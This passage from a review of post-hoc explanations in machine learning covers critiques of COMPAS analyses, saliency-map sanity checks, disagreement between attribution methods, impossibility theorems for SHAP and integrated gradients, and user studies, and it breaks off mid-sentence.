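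### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Rudin considers this last problem more important, and her main example is the best-known criticism of COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, said the score was racially biased. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The regression uses a person's race, sex, age band, prior offences, type of charge and any new arrest within two years to predict whether COMPAS rated them medium or high risk instead of low.

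For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences and no new arrest, the regression estimates a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. The second figure is about 45% higher, which matches ProPublica's claim that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants.

Rudin regards the regression as a surrogate that uses race, and says ProPublica should not have concluded that COMPAS also uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for another source of the racial difference. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up weighted terms for age, age at first arrest and several subscales. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no record, should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve.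 They estimate that each extra year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race".

They also say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, which isn't quite right, since the published regression puts age into three bands. But bands have a similar weakness, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 fall in the same one and are treated alike. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average, the coefficient for race would include part of the effect of age.

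Rudin and colleagues were also outsiders reconstructing a secret model. They fitted the age curve to about 100 people and had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use. They acknowledge that only the makers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. So neither analysis establishes whether COMPAS depends on race after accounting for everything else, which is a better reason to make the model public than to believe either analysis.

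ProPublica told its readers that "Race is not one of the questions" that defendants answer, but it also described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race", which claims too much. Another of its findings, which does not rely on the regression, is that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based on age alone would be just as "unfair" by ProPublica's standard. Unequal error rates therefore don't show that a model uses race, but they are facts about its outputs regardless of how it computes them.

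As an easy fix, Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression is much less objectionable as a summary. It shows that in these data, black defendants got higher scores more often than white defendants who were similar in the other recorded respects. A judge would not read that as "the score is high because this man is black". Rudin grants that such summaries can be useful, and the new name would prevent many misunderstandings. But it would not help people who have to debug the model or contest a single decision, because they need to know what the model computed.

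### Where a network looks

Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, the heat maps of influential pixels. One of her figures has two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Such a map shows which part of the picture the network uses, but not what the network does with it. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see that the maps for wrong classes look just as convincing.

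A saliency map can reveal that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image. Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment and has nothing to do with the patient's health. Rudin concedes that "even an explainable model" would have exposed this fault. Saliency maps are much less useful when a network relies on the relevant part of an image but misuses the information in it.

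Her last argument is that adding an explainer to a black box increases complexity. The organisation then has two models to troubleshoot, and when an explanation looks odd, either could be at fault. Analysts can sometimes settle the question with other evidence, but without it, an odd explanation is only a reason to investigate. For example, when LIME suggested that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheism, its inventors could count how often the word appeared in the training posts.

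An explanation can also leave people unaware of what a model ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would not learn it from a list of the most influential features, because the list covers only features that the model uses.

### Similar inputs, different explanations

Rudin argues mainly from principle and from examples, but other researchers have tested explanation methods directly. If someone changes an input slightly and the prediction stays the same, one would expect the explanation to stay much the same too. At the 2018 WHI meeting, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure this. For an input x, they search its close neighbours for the x′ that gives the largest value of

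‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the list of attributions for x. Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart, and their attributions are (4, 3) and (1, 7). The attributions are 5 apart, so the ratio is 50. No particular value counts as a pass, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier on artificial data, but that their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, they also tested gradient methods and a method that covers up parts of the image. Small changes to the input significantly affected every method's explanations, LIME's most of all. In another test, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one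 version and 0.7307 for the other, but the two saliency maps were very different.

These results don't prove that the explanations were wrong. A network can reach nearly the same output by a different calculation, in which case both maps may be accurate and the network is unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different pictures. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation, but someone who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures would prefer to see only the features the classifier uses consistently.

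*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) measured the accuracy and stability of three explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply correct attributions for comparison. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate. Stability is a poor goal on its own, because a method could be perfectly stable by returning the same useless explanation for every input.

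*OptiLIME* (2020) identifies random sampling as the main source of LIME's instability. Running more random variants reduces this instability, as the BayesLIME tests showed. Another proposal uses real training cases instead, but this can approximate the model badly where those cases are few.

For differences between neighbouring inputs, the usual remedy is smoothing. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME,

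‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of random noise added to the input. Doubling the noise halves the limit, but the explanation then averages over a wider neighbourhood and describes the particular case less well. The guarantee is also weakest for models with steep gradients, where explanations are most likely to jump about, and it concerns stability, not accuracy.

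Smoothing does not seem to have solved the problem in practice. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) still calls LIME unstable by design and says that correlated features and data shifts can affect SHAP. A year later, Günther and colleagues listed sensitivity to the user's settings among the known weaknesses of local explanations. The amount of noise in SmoothGrad is one of those settings.

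### Maps that ignore the network

The opposite failure is an explanation that stays the same when it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and comparing each new saliency map with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal.

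In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised over 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method highlights the same regions for this network as for one trained on the true labels, its maps cannot be showing how the images relate to their labels.

| Method | What happened when the weights were random |
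|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Map changed |
| GradCAM, which marks broad regions using a late layer of the network | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient | Map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the previous two | Map hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Map looked similar, but positive and negative values were scrambled |

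Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. The maps look convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline.

Integrated gradients are a less clear-cut case. Because the formula multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, the shape of the input shows in the attribution map even when the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird after randomising several blocks of layers. But the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The attributions therefore did depend on the network, although someone looking at the map might not have noticed.

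*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object's edges. The paper therefore puts two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains the network to name only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and gave a visibly different map when the network was random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the original tests to networks that locate objects. It describes the two-object version as an attempt to control where the relevant features are.

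The objection shows that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on what the network has learned. But with ordinary photographs of single objects, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

The remedy is to run the tests before relying on a method, and researchers still do so. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes an image classifier designed to produce its own maps. Randomising the classifier's weights produced maps that had a low rank correlation with the originals, although a second measure of similarity was higher. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. A method that used the weights to generate arbitrary speckle would also pass. The test can give good reason to reject a method for a given kind of image,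 but it cannot by itself show that the method's maps are faithful.

### When methods disagree

Many data scientists guard against a bad explanation by using several methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

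Nearly all of those interviewed said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. What they compare is which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. Suppose two methods give these four top features for a loan:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | debt (+) |
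| 3 | age (+) | job (+) |
| 4 | job (+) | home (+) |

*Feature agreement* is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 3 out of 4. *Rank agreement* also requires the same position (2 out of 4), *sign agreement* requires the same sign (2 out of 4), and *signed rank agreement* requires both (1 out of 4). Two other measures use a set of features that the user picks. *Rank correlation* compares how the two methods order the whole set, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Both equal 1 for income, debt and job, because the methods order these three features the same way. The same two explanations therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 1, depending on the measure.

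Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models of tables, news text and photographs. Agreement varied enormously:

| Data | Methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, divided into segments | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |
| News text | Gradient and gradient × input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
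| News text | Most pairs of methods | Rank agreement, top 11 words | below 0.1 |

On the COMPAS data, feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but this means little because the dataset has only seven features. The researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The lender's gradients of 6 and 5 and Shapley values of 4 and 3, for example, are all correct. In the experiments on tables, the raw gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed. The first group measures how fast the output changes, while the second divides up the output. This difference cannot account for all the disagreement, which tended to be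 stronger for text and for complex models. A data scientist who treats the methods as interchangeable will be misled.

How people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. When participants saw a disagreement and gave a reason for their choice, about a third preferred one method for its theory or because it was newer, and another third chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition can hide the faults that explanations are supposed to reveal. A doctor who did this would reject the explanation in which asthma lowers a patient's risk and keep one that looked more sensible.

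The paper also reports that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This is 12 people, because the figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose training the model so that explanations of it agree. They add a penalty to the usual objective:

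(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement between gradient and integrated gradients

On housing data with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement on new cases rose from 87% to 96% between these two methods and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, but still predicted better than logistic regression on all three datasets.

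Methods could also agree because they had all become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that were useless for prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these features in its top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after the new training, so by this measure its explanations had not become less informative.

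This evidence comes from the inventors' own experiments, which did not test whether the new explanations help people make better judgements. The method also changes the model itself, making it more nearly linear, so it does not help anyone who has to explain an existing black box. Explanations can also agree and still be wrong. Günther and colleagues wrote in 2025 that different methods still tend to give widely different results.

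### Deliberate deception

Rudin's argument about unfaithful surrogates concerns honest mistakes, but explanations can also mislead on purpose. A company accused of discrimination may prefer an explanation that makes its model look harmless. Dylan Slack and several of his co-authors on BayesLIME showed in 2020 that a provider can make a biased model yield innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Günther and colleagues add that a provider can exploit the disagreement between methods in a similar way.

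More accurate sampling or smoothing does not solve this, because the provider controls both the model and the explanation. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that auditing explanations after the fact is hard. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or vouch that an explanation holds across a neighbourhood of similar cases. They support these remedies with mathematics but report no trial with real companies. Outsiders would also need a way to check what the developer discloses, or they would still have to trust the company.

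A company that publishes a readable model is easier to check. It could still secretly use a different one, but any applicant could calculate their score from the published model and compare it with the decision they received. If the model is secret, outsiders can at least test its outputs. ProPublica used public records of scores and arrests to find the unequal error rates in COMPAS, without relying on the company's account of how the score works.

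## Is there a mathematical limit to what a post-hoc explanation can tell us?

Experiments have found many unstable and conflicting explanations, but they can't show whether a better method would avoid these faults. Researchers have addressed this question with several theorems about what a recipient can learn from an explanation that is calculated perfectly.

The two lenders discussed earlier use the formulas f = 2a + b + 4ab and g = 4a + 3b, where a stands for a steady job and b for owning a home. Both formulas give an applicant with a job and a home a score of 7. The Shapley values, measured against an applicant with neither, are also the same under both, at 4 for the job and 3 for the home. If both lenders require a score of at least 3, an applicant who sells the home is rejected under f, with 2 points, but approved under g, with 4. The applicant could not have predicted this difference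 from the identical explanations.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart near an input, it is possible to construct two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same attribution. This is stronger than showing that some pairs of models share an explanation, which is expected because any summary leaves something out. Been Kim, who co-founded the WHI workshops, co-wrote the paper.

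### Attribution and guessing

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a starting point, here the model's average output on a baseline of reference cases.

When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M), a *linear* method gives feature j the same attribution it would give if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

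The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the score rises with income near this applicant" and "the score falls". In one example, three models use only income, the applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline consists of two people, who earn £20,000 and £60,000.

| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B | Score, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
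| £35,000 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| £40,000 (applicant) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| £45,000 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| £60,000 (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution for income | 2 | 2 | −2 |

When a model has a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. This attribution is 2 for both models A and B, although a small pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically for incomes between £35,000 and £45,000, but their attributions have opposite signs because C gives a high score to someone who earns £20,000.

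Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 2 answers "falls" with probability p. This user is right about model B with probability p and right about model A with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, just as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. The theorem expresses this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" when the score falls, and specificity is the chance of not answering "falls" when the score rises. Both are measured in the worst case among all models that fit the description. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can have many inputs and respond to only one of them.

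The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the user asks about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible outside that range. Specifically, for any behaviour inside the range, the family must contain the models that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't. The two lenders illustrate the problem, but the theorem doesn't cover them, because their features take only two values and selling the home moves the applicant to the baseline value.

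A positive attribution therefore does not, in general, mean that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does an attribution of zero mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and his co-authors criticise a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that Shapley values alone cannot guarantee this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was false.

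A plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, because it doesn't depend on a baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this narrow task.

### How often attributions mislead

The worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their examples is a family of simple curves that includes f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline values of −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. A user who read the sign of the attribution as the direction of the effect would be wrong in all these cases.

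They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

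The image tests treated each pixel as a feature. Few people want to know what happens when a single pixel changes, so the results on tabular data are more relevant to practice. These networks were small, but they were ordinary trained models, not ones built to defeat the explanation methods.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. A single query, f(1, 0) = 2, tells the first lender's applicant what selling the home would do. To find out whether a continuous feature matters at all, a user can run the model on n random values of it and see whether the output ever changes. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. By their formula, the chance of detecting it is

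1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 92% after five queries. There are no false alarms, because the output of a model that ignores the feature never changes. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

SHAP may also need thousands of queries, but many of them concern cases far from the applicant. Knowing that the model's steepness is limited doesn't help SHAP, because the theorem still holds for such models. Direct querying requires access to the model, and someone refused a loan by a secret formula rarely has it.

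An explanation method may also suit one range of inputs and not another. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, approximate the black box with a simpler function. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. For any such method, the explanation doesn't match the model in at least one neighbourhood.

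### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau's theorem concerns particular questions about a model. In a 2025 paper, since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model at all. They start with the family of models that the recipient considers possible. The *prediction set* contains the models in this family that give the observed output for the case. The *explanation set* contains the models in the prediction set that would also receive the same explanation.

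For example, suppose an applicant knows that the lender's formula has the form αa + βb + γab. A score of 7 means that α + β + γ = 7. Shapley values of 4 and 3 narrow this to α = 4 − γ/2 and β = 3 − γ/2. If the applicant also knows that the lender never gives extra points for combinations, then γ = 0 and the formula must be 4a + 3b. Otherwise γ could be anything, so the applicant can't work out the score without a home, 4 − γ/2, even though the explanation has ruled out many formulas.

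To compare the two sets, Günther and his co-authors use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average match over many repetitions:

R_n = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a single model scores 0 on average, because it cannot adapt to the coin tosses. A set that can fit any labels scores 1. An explanation is *informative* if the explanation set has a lower complexity than the prediction set.

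This definition excludes some explanations that are faithful but useless. For example, "The score is 7 because the score is 7" rules out nothing. A gradient is almost as uninformative for a decision tree. It is zero nearly everywhere, so it rules out only the trees whose output jumps exactly at the applicant's values, and there are too few of these to lower the complexity.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
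|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the new score is given |

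A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of input. The gradient of such a function can still be a poor guide to nearby points, because one can bend the function in a tiny region around the applicant, which changes the gradient there but barely changes the other outputs. Low curvature prevents this because the slope can change only slowly, so the gradient at one point gives some information about nearby points.

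SHAP uses the model's outputs across much of the input space, but marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other cases in regions so small that they contain no case sharing a feature value with the applicant.

The same holds for additive models, where SHAP seems to work perfectly. In an additive model without pairwise terms, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. If the curves can jump by any amount, the height at age 61 implies nothing about the height at age 62. Doctors reading the pneumonia model don't have this problem, because they see the whole curve.

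Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help. Günther and his co-authors state that if each explanation is uninformative, so is any number of them together.

### Explanations that cover a region

A recipient who cannot assume that the model is simple can ask for an explanation with a guarantee about a whole region. Three kinds are informative even for very large families of models:

- A *locally stable* gradient comes with a promise that, within a distance r of the case, the gradients at any two points differ by at most δ times the distance between them. This makes gradients informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness.
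- A *perfect anchor* is a rule with a precision of 100%, so that practically everyone who meets it gets the same decision.
- A *strong counterfactual* is the nearest input with a different decision. If the smallest change that wins approval is a pay rise of £15,000, the applicant also knows that no smaller change would be enough.

Ordinary software provides none of these guarantees. It searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, and it only estimates an anchor's precision.

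The result for imperfect anchors shows how demanding the definition is. Most people would find a rule with 99% precision useful, however complicated the model is. Under the definition, it is uninformative because a deep tree could still give any decision to any finite sample of the cases that meet the rule, by confining the exceptions to tiny regions. The definition suits an applicant who needs certainty about a particular case better than an analyst who cares about averages.

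*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies checking the guarantees through outside auditors, or groups of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for inconsistencies. It proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) also proposes working with regions. It finds that LIME and local Shapley values cannot reliably identify the features that matter for a prediction, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. Its method divides the inputs into regions where similar features matter, then applies a global attribution method within each one. The paper reports that this gives more faithful and stable explanations, but it does not by itself provide the kind of guarantee that Günther et al. ask for.

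### Do the theorems describe trained models?

Defenders of post-hoc methods can object that the theorems cover every model in a huge family, including many that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and his co-authors accept that trained models may have extra structure that helps attributions, but their experiments suggest that this structure doesn't help SHAP or integrated gradients much, at least in small networks.

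As counterevidence, Günther and his co-authors point to accurate image classifiers that researchers have built with low curvature. Gradients are informative for such models. However, the definition covers only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much. Gradients are informative for any finite limit on curvature, even one so high that they provide almost no information about neighbouring cases. Nobody knows how low the limit must be for the explanations to be useful in practice.

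One could also object that a local explanation only has to justify one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and his co-authors reply that the methods test the model on other inputs, so their results necessarily depend on what it does there. Ordinary language supports this reply, because an applicant who hears "we refused you because of your income" will assume that a different income could have changed the decision, which is a claim about another input.

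The theorems don't rule out useful explanations of a trained model, but they do mean that a developer who offers one should also show that the model is simple enough or that the explanation holds for a region. Günther and his co-authors doubt that, without such evidence, current local explanations are fit for auditing or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act.

### Explanations as hypotheses

In science, an explanation could be useful as a suggestion even if it guarantees nothing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares complex models to human experts, who often decide well but give inaccurate accounts of how they did it. In studies Oh cites, the reasoning experts reported often differed from what they paid attention to. People still rely on experts with a good record, and Oh argues that scientists can treat models and their explanations similarly.

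Oh calls the process *mediated understanding*. For example, an attribution might suggest a biological mechanism, which scientists then test by experiment, using the result to help decide what to look for in the model next. Oh also proposes *bounded factivity*, under which an explanation may simplify, as many scientific models do, provided its users state and test its limits.

The comparison with experts only weakly supports post-hoc explanations. A good record justifies trusting an expert's decisions, but not their stated reasons, which are the counterpart of a post-hoc explanation. The appeal to experiments is stronger, because a test can confirm a hypothesis wherever it came from. But the method has to produce good hypotheses more often than chance, or scientists might as well pick features at random. Oh accepts this and explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution.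 This may exclude many methods, since Bilodeau and his co-authors found that nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work for a task without knowing a great deal about the data and the model.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes what post-hoc explanations cannot establish. Scientists can check that a model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match real outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works, so a faithful explanation of a reliable model can still be wrong about the world.

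One example is a set of networks that learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so details of the images could reveal the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful, but researchers needed knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from to recognise that the markers were not a sign of disease.

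Testing at new hospitals would not help if the misleading feature accompanied the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A model that relies on their posture and one that relies on their lungs would make identical predictions on every available image. To distinguish the models, researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. They could create this case by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions all its patients the same way. Either approach depends on knowledge from outside the model and its explanation.

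Even a model that was right about every possible input might reach its answers by a different process from the one in nature. For example, two programs can both correctly add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one by adding each in turn and the other by using a formula.

Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest how something might work but cannot alone establish how it does work. A suggestion needs a connection to existing theory, other evidence or a possible experiment even to count as a serious hypothesis. The 2024 defence already called for empirical tests, and Oh and Jin make clear that the justification has to come from outside the explanation.

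The same limit applies to interpretable models. The pneumonia model's asthma graph faithfully showed what an accurate model had learned, but it was wrong about how dangerous asthma is. Designers can build known causes into a model, but then that knowledge comes from the designers, not from reading the model.

### A call for foundations

The theorems depend on exact definitions of what an explanation is for, and most research on explanations lacks them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize such foundations over inventing more methods. Their co-authors include Rudin and Semenova, who build interpretable models, and Lakkaraju, who has worked on several methods for explaining black boxes.

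The researchers used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing new methods, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With an error rate of around 12%, the 11% figure could be well off, but the finding that most papers propose new methods is fairly safe.

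They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Although 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76% said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. The sample was small, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to respond, as the researchers acknowledge.

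Deep learning also began with methods that worked and acquired theory later, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that its progress was easy to measure because anyone could see predictions improve on a benchmark. Explanation methods have no comparable measure, so researchers can keep producing them without knowing whether they are getting better. This argument is convincing for methods that claim to help people in general, but less so where someone has named a task and measured success at it, as Bilodeau and colleagues did.

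They don't ask researchers to stop developing methods. Their checklist says that each paper should state a precise goal and a concrete use, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, and include an evaluation with the intended users. They give counterfactual explanations as an example of a precise goal, although researchers still have to specify which changes are feasible. For example, an applicant can't become younger.

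## Do explanations help the people who read them?

The theorems concern what an ideal reader could infer from an explanation. Real readers are busy, misread charts and sometimes trust them for bad reasons, so only experiments with people can show whether explanations help. These experiments measure at least four different outcomes:

- understanding, or whether people can say what the model will do
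- trust, or how confident people are in the model and how closely they follow it
- error detection, or whether they notice when the model is wrong
- decision accuracy, or whether their final decisions are right

An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability into three levels. In an *application-grounded* test, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using explanations written by other people as a baseline. An application-grounded test gives direct evidence that a system does its job, but it is expensive and gives little evidence about other jobs.

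A *human-grounded* test uses a simpler task that ordinary people can do. They might predict the model's output, say what change to the input would alter it, or pick the better of two explanations. Such a test can show which explanations are easy to follow, but not whether doctors who use them will treat patients better. Asking people which explanation they prefer is the weakest version of the test. In the user study of the Bayesian Case Model, for example, prototypes helped participants even though the participants did not significantly prefer them.

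A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people. The researcher chooses a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules, and shows that a method improves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Much of the work on optimal rule lists and trees is evaluated this way. This work can prove that no shorter list is equally accurate on the training data, but not that readers will use the shorter list better.

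### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others could see only its output. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

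The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

| Outcome | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Gap between the guess and the model's prediction | Smallest for the visible two-feature model |
| Stated trust | Confidence in the model, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one |
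| Trust in practice | Gap between the person's estimate and the model's | No significant difference between those two models |
| Error detection | The same gap, for an apartment the model overprices | Smaller when the weights were visible, so people corrected the model less |
| Decision accuracy | Gap between the person's estimate and the real price | Little difference, though the visible eight-feature model did worst |

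The overpriced apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see this weight lowered the predicted price less than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, people were more accurate with any of the models than without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model were the most accurate.

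A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave much the same results, except that the difference in stated trust was no longer significant. The third looked for a difference in trust using a more sensitive measure:

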